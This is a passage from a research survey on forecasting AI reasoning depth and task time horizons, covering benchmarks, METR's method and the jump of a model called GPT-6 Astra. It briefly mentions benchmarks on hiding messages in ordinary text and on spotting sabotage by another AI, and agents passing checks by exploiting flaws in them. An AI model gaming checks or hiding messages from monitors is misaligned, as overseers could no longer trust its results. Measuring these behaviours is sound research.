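The greatest risk is that a public generator can produce training data as easily as test questions. Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on problems from a modified DeepRD, raising the lookahead in stages. The model reached 98 percent accuracy in a single pass at a lookahead of up to 256. Much larger models had failed on the original DeepRD problems at a lookahead of 16 to 32. Some of the skill carried over to other tests, but less than the depth figure suggests. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to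 a lookahead of 48 scored below a control copy, trained only to follow instructions, on six of 14 other reasoning benchmarks. A developer that trained on such a generator between two model releases could produce several doublings of "reliable depth" with little change in general reasoning. Keeping one problem family private would help detect this.

### Linking easy tests to hard ones

Old results remain useful if researchers can place different tests on one scale. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, does this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho and colleagues apply a version of it to whole benchmarks. They assume that a model with capability *C*, on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α*, gets a score of

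score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When *C* equals *D*, the score is 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73 percent, and a model two units above scores 88 percent.

Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy test and a middle model scores 88 percent. On a harder test, the middle model scores 27 percent and a new model scores 73 percent. If both slopes are 1, each model is two units above the previous one, so the old and new models are four units apart even though they never took the same test.

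Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method depends on models that were tested on several benchmarks, and the available scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It gives each model a single ability score, though some models are better at code and others at images. It also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which matter most for a depth trend, because few models have done well on them yet.

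Other corrections estimate the difficulty of individual questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) does this for 25 benchmarks and releases the results. It does not use the plain failure rate, because a question that only weak models have failed may not be hard. However, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that all such estimates may change when the group of test-takers or questions changes.

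### Whether progress has a unit

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals, so scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. On a linked scale, the step from 27 to 50 percent equals one unit and the step from 27 to 88 percent equals three only because the researchers chose a particular S-shaped curve. Other curves fit the benchmark data about equally well. Without the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, the scores can only rank the models.

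Lewis concedes that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same, and thinks the bigger problem is that the tests change along with the models. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024. The number of new reasoning benchmarks was growing at about that time, and Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. The speedup might therefore come partly from the tests, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Ho and colleagues' method can also report an acceleration when there is none, as it did 38 percent of the time on average in their simulations of steady progress.

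Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis doubts that capability is proportional to them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this single version update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI.

Much of this objection does not apply to reliable depth. Steps can be counted and have a true zero, so a reliable depth of 20 is twice a depth of 10, whichever curve a statistician uses. If the generator, rule set and success threshold stay fixed, "reliable depth doubled in a year" is a factual claim about what the models can do on that test.

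But it does not mean that the models became twice as capable. Lewis compares this to digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat from memory. Most people manage about seven, and a memory athlete may reach the hundreds without being more intelligent in general. Huang and colleagues' small Qwen model is a similar case. The forecast does not need capability to be proportional to depth, but it needs a stable relation between depth and the length of work that agents complete, and counting steps cannot provide one.

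Linking tests also loses the advantage of measuring depth in steps, a natural unit. If a model has passed every level of a depth-10 test and another benchmark determines its place on the scale, converting that place back into steps depends on the assumed curve. Forecasters who want to count doublings of depth should therefore extend the test generator and rerun older models where they can, report bounds where they cannot, and use linked scales mainly to check how models rank.

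## Estimating growth in depth without written reasoning

The longest record of one test across model generations covers single-pass answers. Researchers have put the same questions to models from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), but they measured in minutes of human work rather than inference steps. The few results that count steps show less regular progress.

### Competition math without working

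Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, tested models on easy competition math and made them answer immediately. The roughly 900 problems came mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. Greenblatt then used METR's method for agents, which fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time *t* a person would need:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

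When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its time horizon at a 50 percent threshold. The exponent *k* sets how fast success falls as problems get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every nine months.

Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME, a selective American high-school exam, instead of timing people. If every estimate were off by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, but an error that grew with difficulty would change it. For example, if one problem takes people four times as long as another but the model rates it as taking eight times as long, the estimates show three doublings instead of two. If that pattern held across all the problems, a reported doubling time of nine months would really be about 13.5 months.

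The other obvious danger is that the model has memorized the answers. Greenblatt rejected several better-known problem sets because Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80 to 90 percent of the problems correctly and did no worse on the hard ones than on the easy ones. A model that was working out the answers should do worse on hard problems. Success did fall with difficulty on the problems Greenblatt kept.

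### From math to 43 benchmarks

In June 2026, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues extended this work to 14 models and 43 benchmarks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also known as *Think Fast*. The benchmarks cover math, code, general knowledge, tool use, and safety-related skills such as hiding a message in ordinary text. A later run used about 29,000 questions from 37 of the benchmarks. The headline trend uses only questions with very short answers, because a model asked to write a program can reason in the comments.

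The first of the team's two measures of a question's difficulty was the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks included these times, and the team ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of real human times.

The other measure was how much written reasoning a question takes. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, attempted each question eight times. The team recorded the fewest reasoning tokens in any successful attempt and dropped questions the model never solved. Token counts probably reflect the number of steps better than minutes do, although a wordy solution to a shallow problem also uses many tokens.

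GPT-5.5 reached 50 percent success on questions that take a person about three minutes, or o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. The table shows how fast the horizon grew on each measure.

| Measure of difficulty | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human time, main set | 373 days | 167 to 691 days |
| Human time, measured times only | 349 days | 166 to 1,883 days |
| o3-mini reasoning tokens | 437 days | 341 to 571 days |

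Within single domains, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days, a range that includes Greenblatt's figure of nine months (about 274 days) for math. All of these doubling times are longer than the 182 days METR reported for agents allowed to reason in writing.

### How firm is the one-year figure?

When the team leaves out questions with estimated human times, the central estimate hardly changes, but the interval widens, and its slow end becomes a doubling time of more than five years. Most of the headline figure's precision therefore depends on Claude's guesses about how long people would take. The token measure has the narrowest interval, partly because the team treated each token count as exact.

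Long questions are scarce, and one reader noted in the LessWrong discussion of *Estimating no-CoT task-completion time horizons of frontier AI models* that all the questions longer than half an hour come from a single short-answer task. In that task, the model tries to spot sabotage by another AI, and its score is the share of sabotage it catches at a fixed, low rate of false alarms. This may explain why, as another reader noticed, Opus 4.7 seems good at questions under a minute and at questions of about an hour, but poor at five-minute ones.

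Ward and colleagues replied that removing any one benchmark or adding longer tasks leaves the trend much the same. The reader answered that the sabotage task appears in two versions, which should be removed together. That seems right, though removing both would probably affect the horizons of the newest models more than the slope since 2019.

The interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of models. To calculate the interval, the team resampled benchmarks, questions and repeated answers 10,000 times, but always used the same models. Dropping any one model made little difference. However, some early models are no longer available, so the team used the closest public versions instead.

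A model that has learned more facts will also get a longer horizon without reasoning any more deeply, because some of the benchmarks test recall, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. Removing the recall questions would help only partly, since many reasoning problems are shorter for someone who remembers a useful result.

### Chains of remembered facts

Greenblatt's chained-fact questions, such as the one about Tesla's age and the chemical elements, come closer to measuring depth. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 percent of the two-step questions and 3.9 percent of the three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 and 34 percent. Greenblatt chose questions with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score under 5 percent.

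The models knew the facts, so their failures without writing must come mostly from linking the facts together. Opus 4.5 got 99.7 percent of the individual steps right when Greenblatt asked them separately, and 96.8 percent of the full chains when it could reason in writing. But when Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 completed all the two- and three-step chains and more than 75 percent of the four-step chains. Using a fact just retrieved from memory to retrieve another seems to be much harder than following a chain through text.

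The estimate also depends on which facts the questions use. With better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy on two-step questions rose from 31 to 52 percent, which would raise its reliable depth from one to two at a 50 percent threshold. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60 to 53 percent on the same set, and Greenblatt could not determine why.

Opus 4.5 did worse on these chains than the older Opus 4, but this does not refute a trend that spans seven years. If the horizon doubles every 373 days, a model released six months after another should have a horizon only 1.4 times as long, and a change in training priorities could easily outweigh that gain. So even a sound long-run trend can be a poor guide to whether the next model will beat the last one.

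### Why layers should matter

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer performs many operations in parallel but can build only on the output of earlier layers. *Opaque serial depth* explains that the longest chain of dependent operations in one pass therefore has about as many steps as the model has layers.

Suppose a look-up, such as finding Tesla's age at death, takes ten layers. A model with 100 layers could do at most ten look-ups in a row, and fewer if the next fact is stored in a layer that the computation has already passed. Making the layers wider would let the model hold more facts and do more at once, but it would not let the model do more than ten look-ups in a row.

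Padding the prompt with meaningless numbers similarly gives the model extra positions to compute in, each with the same stack of layers. This can help a lot even though the longest chain stays the same. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that 500 such numbers raised GPT-6 Astra's score on competition math by 12 points.

Single-pass depth can grow if models get more layers or if they learn to use fewer layers per step. At OpenAI, most of the growth must have come from using fewer layers per step. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the computation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so added depth can account for at most one doubling since 2023. Models can't keep reducing the layers they use per step forever, because a step needs at least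 one layer, but nobody knows how close they are to that limit.

This should be easier to study in models with public weights, because anyone can count their layers. Ward and colleagues analyzed 35 such models. But larger models usually have more layers, parameters and training compute, so a correlation with any one of these is weak evidence that it is responsible.

### Astra's jump

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was far above the trend. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of competition math without written reasoning, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about three doublings, or more than three years of growth at the rate in *Think Fast*. The institute warns that Astra may have been trained on some of the problems.

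On the *Think Fast* questions, Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks and scored an average of 19.5 points higher across all 37. The gains varied widely. Accuracy rose from 28 to 92 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, and from 44 to 100 percent on causal reasoning, but only from 25 to 31 percent on sudoku. Some of the overall gain may be due to a new prompt that was better at getting immediate answers.

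These scores are hard to convert into a horizon because Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten benchmarks. The ordinary fit gives 2.5 hours. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours that Astra always fails, lowers it to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's score no longer varies gives 9 minutes. The team judges the horizon to be between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

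This is the same problem as with outgrown tests, but it is harder to correct. The imaginary failures are plausible, since it would be surprising if Astra could do a 32-hour task in one pass, but the estimate depends heavily on how many the team invents. With a single imaginary benchmark of two-hour tasks, the central estimate is 1.1 hours.

The fitted curve is also very flat. With the imaginary tasks included, *k* is about 0.55, so doubling the length of a question lowers Astra's chance of success only from 50 to 41 percent. If every minute of work carried the same risk of error, the chance would fall to 25 percent. Human time evidently explains only a small part of what makes a question hard for Astra. The flatness also makes Astra's horizon at an 80 percent threshold short, at just 1.5 minutes.

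### Minutes and steps

Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without written reasoning* shows how far apart the two units can be. Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of the prompts end by asking the model to find the inventor a capital city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each identifies the city differently.

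| How the question identifies the city | Steps | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

At a 50 percent threshold, Astra's reliable depth here is five and Sol's is below three. Subramani's overall impression from the 24 prompts is similar, with Astra managing four to five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two to three. Subramani made up many of the questions, so memorized answers probably don't explain the gap.

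Subramani also thinks someone who knew the facts could answer any of the non-puzzle questions in under two minutes. Astra often fails at these questions, even though its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. A long math problem may contain a lot of arithmetic that a model can do in parallel, while a two-minute trivia chain can be almost entirely sequential.

Only one comparison counts steps and reaches back several generations, and it is informal. In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, Baert (2026) generated short programs that repeatedly update four variables and asked OpenAI models for the final value of one of them. At a 50 percent success rate, Astra could handle programs about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could.

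Dividing one ratio by the other shows that Sol could handle programs only about 1.75 times as long as GPT-4 could. On this test, the length of program that models could handle doubled less than once in more than three years, then doubled twice with one further release, Astra. At one doubling every 373 days, it would have doubled about three times over the same three years. If other tests show the same pattern, the smooth trend in minutes comes largely from knowledge and parallel work, and single-pass depth stayed fairly flat until Astra.

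Program length is also an imperfect measure of inference depth. Baert's sample program has 20 lines, but only 11 affect the answer, and the longest chain of dependent lines is eight. Baert also found that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long program without doing every step, because operations such as division make some answers much more likely than others. On stricter versions that use only operations without this effect, every model scored lower, and Astra's lead shrank to about a factor of three.

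Even a threefold lead exceeds the factor of two that Pachocki's statement allows for added depth. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes OpenAI's move to recurrent depth, which means running some layers more than once. Subramani suggests that looping helps because it gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in early layers. Baert says that in some looped designs, a later word's early layers can use the results of an earlier word's late layers, so the chain of hidden steps could grow with the text and no longer be limited by the number of layers. OpenAI has not published the details, so it is unknown whether Astra works this way.

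### A fair extrapolation

Ward and colleagues extended their trend to about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The slow end of their interval gives almost 10 minutes by 2030. At the fast end, doubling every 167 days from the same starting point in April 2026 would give about half an hour at the start of 2028 and ten hours at the start of 2030.

Astra's estimated range reached their 2028 figure, and probably their 2030 one, within five months. For September 2026, the central trend implies about 3 minutes and the fast end about 4, both below the lowest estimate for Astra. The interval describes the average slope, so a forecast for a particular model must also allow for scatter around the trend line. That scatter is large and hard to measure, since the estimate for GPT-5.5 alone ranges from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

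A forecaster could start from Astra's likely range of 15 to 40 minutes and apply the old growth rates. At one doubling every 373 days, the horizon at the start of 2028 would be about 40 to 100 minutes. Using the full interval for the growth rate widens this to between 25 minutes and 5 hours. These figures assume Astra was a single jump and the earlier pace resumes. They will be too low if looping makes further gains easy, and too high for developers that do not adopt whatever produced the jump.

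The data don't allow a comparable range for inference depth, because Baert's ratios cover only three models and most of the growth falls between two of them. Measured depth also depends on the task. Astra's single-pass depth is at least ten steps on a look-up task, where it got every question right on chains of up to ten steps, but about five on Subramani's rarer facts.

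## Estimating growth in depth with written reasoning

Agents write out their reasoning on long jobs, so the forecast depends more on the trend with written reasoning than on the single-pass trend, but there is less evidence for it. Several tests show large gains since 2024, but none covers enough model generations to show whether reliable depth grew steadily or mostly in a single jump, when developers began training models to reason at length.

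### Adding up long lists

The running-total test by Sinha and colleagues isolates a model's ability to carry out a plan by giving it both the plan and the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99, and the plan is a list of words whose numbers the model must add up. For each model, the researchers searched for the longest list it could add correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

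| Model | Release | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, answering at once | December 2024 | under 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | over 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 432 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 120 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 384 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2,176 |

R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3, so model size does not explain the gap between them. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain it either. A Gemma model improved only slightly when the team took a majority vote over many of its answers, using as many tokens as written reasoning would. Training to reason also stopped earlier mistakes from causing new ones. Qwen3 models with written reasoning were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong.

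We cannot estimate a growth rate from these results. A line from R1 to GPT-5 implies a doubling time of about six weeks. Ending the line at Grok 4 gives three months, and ending it at Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a year and a half. The differences between developers are too large for seven months of results to reveal a trend.

The figures are also noisy, because the team ran each leading model only 20 to 50 times. With 50 runs, a model measured at 80 percent could have a true rate of 69 or 91 percent. If every step carries the same risk of error, the true list length could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.4 times the reported one. GPT-5's fivefold lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is too large to be explained by this noise, but the order of Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 could easily be due to chance.

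### Running programs by hand

LongReasonArena covers a longer period. Ding and colleagues took programming exercises from the website LeetCode and asked models to work out the answer for a given input step by step, without running code. They measured a problem's length by the number of lines a reference program executes on that input. A three-line loop that runs ten times counts as 30 lines. Level 1 problems take 100 to 10,000 lines, level 2 up to 100,000, and level 3 up to a million.

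The table shows five of the 14 models. The last column is a rough estimate of the length at which each model succeeds half the time. It comes from placing the level 1 and level 2 scores at those levels' median lengths, 1,197 and 30,683 lines, and drawing a straight line between them on a logarithmic scale.

| Model | Release | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Lines at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
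| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 25.0% | 7.3% | 4.3% | under 1,200 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 62.8% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 4,600 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 65.4% | 36.6% | 22.4% | 6,800 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 84.2% | 48.3% | 27.8% | 26,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 66.1% | 29.1% | 17.6% | 4,900 |

A straight line is reasonable here because accuracy falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of lines. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, R², the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for, is 0.964. GPT-5's accuracy drops by about 8 percentage points with each doubling in length. If the risk of error per line were constant, its accuracy would fall much faster, from 84 percent at level 1 to about 1 percent at level 2.

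The high R² describes how one model's accuracy falls as problems get longer, so it is not evidence of regular growth. Two models released a year apart could each have an R² of 0.96 whether progress between them was fast, slow or absent.

Line counts are also a loose measure of reasoning steps. Ding and colleagues estimate that working through one line takes at least ten tokens. The open model QwQ could write only about 32,000 tokens, enough for about 3,200 lines, yet it solved 13 percent of the level 3 problems, which take at least 100,000. It must have found shortcuts or guessed. The team tried to limit this by discarding any problem on which GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved all five level 3 examples. That filter probably lowers those two models' scores more than the others', so the table may understate the progress from o3 to GPT-5.

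From o1 to GPT-5, the 50 percent length doubled about every three months. The doubling time fell from eight months between o1 and o3 to two months between o3 and GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 came out three months after GPT-5, but its 50 percent length was close to o1's. A higher effort setting makes little difference to these results, since high effort added only 1.5 points to GPT-5's score at level 2.

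### Logic grids

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 puzzles about a row of houses. Each occupant has a different name, drink, hobby and so on, and the model must use clues such as "Arnold is not in the first house" to fill in a grid. With *N* houses and *M* attributes there are (*N*!)^*M* possible arrangements, from 4 in the smallest puzzles to about 10^17 in the largest. The hardest group has 200 puzzles with at least 10 billion arrangements each.

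| Model | All puzzles | Hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 1.0% |
| o1-preview | 71.4% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 28.5% |
| o1 | 81.0% | 42.5% |

This looks like a jump. The older models also reasoned in writing, because Lin and colleagues told every model to show its steps, but the new models had learned to do so at much greater length. GPT-4o wrote about 540 tokens on average and o1-preview about 5,300.

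Lin and colleagues suggested that the fall in accuracy on larger puzzles reflects inherent limits on current models' reasoning. Later models soon solved most of those puzzles. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy as 87.4 percent in May 2025. Four months later, *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) listed a new Qwen3 reasoning model at 97.5 percent. Even if all that model's failures were in the hardest group, it would still have solved 87.5 percent of that group, about twice o1's share.

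At that point the test could no longer rank the best models. GPT-5 scored 92.7 percent and o3 scored 94.3, although GPT-5 was far ahead on LongReasonArena. Small differences between reports also matter near the ceiling. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is 92.4 percent in the second report, five points higher than in the first, perhaps because the second used a different version or setup.

*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) has since added 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten attributes. Output limits probably distorted its results on the original puzzles too. With at most 4,096 tokens per answer, a small Qwen3 model trained to reason at length solved 27.5 percent of them, while a version trained to follow instructions solved 66.1 percent.

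Puzzle size is not the same as inference depth, and its growth rate depends heavily on how it is counted. In *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), GPT-4o mini solved 36 percent of puzzles with two houses and three attributes, and o3-mini solved 42 percent with four houses and five attributes. Between those two sizes, the number of cells to fill rises from 6 to 20, which is less than two doublings, while the number of possible arrangements rises from 8 to about 8 million, which is 20 doublings.

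### A steady climb or a single jump

Let *H* be the longest problem a model can handle at a fixed success threshold, and *t* its release date. Steady exponential growth means that

log₂ *H* = *a* + *bt*

and the doubling time is 1/*b*. If the arrival of reasoning models explains everything, then

log₂ *H* = *a* + *Jr*

where *r* is 1 for models trained to reason at length and 0 for others, and *J* is the size of the jump in doublings. A third curve, *a* + *bt* + *Jr*, allows for both. The choice matters a great deal for a forecast. The first curve continues at the old pace, the second predicts no further growth, and the third continues at whatever pace held apart from the jump.

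A back-test can help choose between the curves. The forecaster hides the newest models' results, fits each curve to the rest, and checks which one comes closest to the hidden results. On LongReasonArena, this means hiding GPT-5's results and fitting the curves to those of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, all from the same developer.

GPT-4o's 50 percent length is hard to estimate because it is below the median of the easiest level. Setting it to 1,200 lines gives an upper bound, but if GPT-4o's accuracy falls with length as fast as o1's does, the length is closer to 90 lines. The table shows what each curve would have forecast for August 2025.

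| Curve | Forecast, in lines |
|---|---|
| Steady growth, with GPT-4o at 1,200 | 14,000 |
| Steady growth, with GPT-4o at 90 | 50,000 |
| Jump, then no growth | 5,600 |
| Jump, then growth at the pace from o1 to o3 | 9,400 |

GPT-5's result was about 26,000. The steady-growth forecast was off by about a factor of two, too low or too high depending on the guess for GPT-4o. A guess of around 330 lines would have made it almost perfect. Both jump curves were too low, but the one with no growth after the jump would have been nearly right for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later. With so few models, which curve forecasts best depends on which model is hidden.

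The three usable points (o1, o3 and GPT-5) and the upper bound for GPT-4o are too few to tell the curves apart. Showing how fast *H* was growing before reasoning models would require at least two exact results from that period, and there are none. The test by Sinha and colleagues has the same gap, because its only comparison from before the jump, DeepSeek-V3, gives only a bound.

No depth test with written reasoning seems to cover both the models of 2024 and those of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* reports scores on a test with depth labels. GPT-4o was near chance by depth 8, and DeepSeek-V3.1, running without extended reasoning, was near chance by depth 20. Qwen3.5-397B, from 2026, still scored 40 percent at depth 28. These results are consistent with progress, but they don't fill the gap because the models come from different developers and the newer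 two also differ in whether they reason at length.

The variable *r* is becoming hard to define. Qwen3-235B scored 37.7 percent on ZebraLogic in May 2025 with its reasoning mode off. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives 94.2 percent for an updated version, in a comparison of models without a reasoning mode. Newer models probably write long working into their ordinary replies, so the label no longer shows which models reason at length.

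The combined curve is the most plausible description, because written reasoning clearly caused a large gain and scores kept rising afterward. But its growth rate ranges from a doubling every two months to almost no growth, depending on the models chosen. The forecast's second premise, that reliable depth has grown regularly, is therefore unproven for written reasoning.

### Release date or compute

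Release date is the obvious horizontal axis for a forecast that must give dates. An alternative is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. If depth grew with compute, plotting one against the other would show whether a year of fast growth was due to better methods or just more spending.

However, compute does not explain the largest gains. In May 2025, the same Qwen3-235B network scored 80.3 percent on ZebraLogic with its reasoning mode on and 37.7 percent with it off. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all scored zero on the hardest puzzles. A curve against compute would need a separate term for reasoning training, and few developers of closed models publish how much compute they used. The forecaster would also have to predict future compute to give a date. Release date is more practical, as long as the forecast fits a separate line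 for each developer or tracks only the best model at each date.

### How 2,176 steps and depth 16 can both be true

GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in August 2025. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which came out eight months later, stayed accurate on ProLong only up to about depth 16. These results aren't directly comparable because the count of numbers added is a different measure from ProLong's depth.

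A sum of 2,176 numbers has little inference depth for its length because many of the additions can happen in parallel. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes 12 rounds, so the inference depth is at most 12 even if the model writes the additions one after another. Sinha and colleagues also tested chains of two-by-two matrix multiplications, which they consider more sequential, but these can be done in pairs too.

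ProLong's depth figure, by contrast, leaves out most of the steps in a proof. A typical depth-20 proof has about 1,820 rules, which makes it close to GPT-5's longest sum in total steps.

Finding the next step is also harder in ProLong than in a running total, where the next word on the list determines what the model looks up. In a ProLong proof, the model has to find the right rule among hundreds and keep track of unfinished branches. Ding and colleagues saw how much this matters when they gave QwQ two simple tasks. The first was to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. About 98 percent of QwQ's arithmetic was correct, but it often lost track of which numbers it had already seen, and it failed completely on lists of 1,000. The second was to trace a word through a grid of letters, going back after each dead end. QwQ struggled with words of only 20 letters.

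Steps also differ in size. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave models the formal rules of 35 games and asked for the position after a move. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole position right 95.6 percent of the time. If that accuracy held for every move, the model could follow about five moves at an 80 percent threshold, compared with 120 additions in the running-total test.

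## Measuring growth in the length of tasks AI agents complete

Researchers have only scattered measurements of reasoning depth but a much fuller record of time horizons, which the forecast aims to predict. METR has estimated them for models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to those of late 2026. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially over that period and seem to have doubled faster since about 2023. Estimates for the newest agents are much less certain, because METR keeps running out of tasks that are hard enough for these agents.

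### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and an automatic check that marks the result as a success or failure. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

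Next, METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, which is twice the faster time and half the slower one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid human timings for 29 percent of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

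The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. METR adjusts this setup on a small, separate set of tasks. The agent usually gets six to eight attempts at each task in the main set, with a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers look for attempts that passed the check by exploiting a flaw in it, and rescore them where necessary.

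METR then fits a curve to each agent's results, using the formula Greenblatt borrowed for competition math. The curve crosses 50 percent at the agent's time horizon, *h*, and an exponent, *β*, sets how steeply it falls. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the agent's record of successes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

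Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points has a *β* of 1 and crosses 50 percent at two hours, which is the agent's time horizon. The curve predicts a success rate of 67 percent on one-hour tasks and 33 percent on four-hour tasks.

METR calculates a 95 percent interval by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve each time. It estimates the trend by plotting the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitting a straight line. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method does not assume exponential growth.

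### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not how long an agent can work before it fails. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An agent with a two-hour time horizon may consistently complete some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the agents and tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied, repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, that figure would be about 60 percent. Something other than length evidently determines whether an agent can do a particular task.

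The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and an employee who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. Horizons differ widely between kinds of work, so a figure for software is weak evidence of the horizon for legal research, for example.

The curve also cannot show why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a website of math problems that people solve by writing code. It describes the logistic curve as a convenient form that does not explain how reasoning gets worse on harder problems. An agent that loses track of a long deduction could have the same curve as one that lacks a piece of knowledge. So even a very regular trend in time horizons does not show that reasoning depth is the cause.

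### The trend and its revisions

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR was fairly confident only that the true rate was between one and four doublings a year.

In January 2026, METR revised its tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly to fix confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that agents could cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models and compared the trends.

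| Period | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

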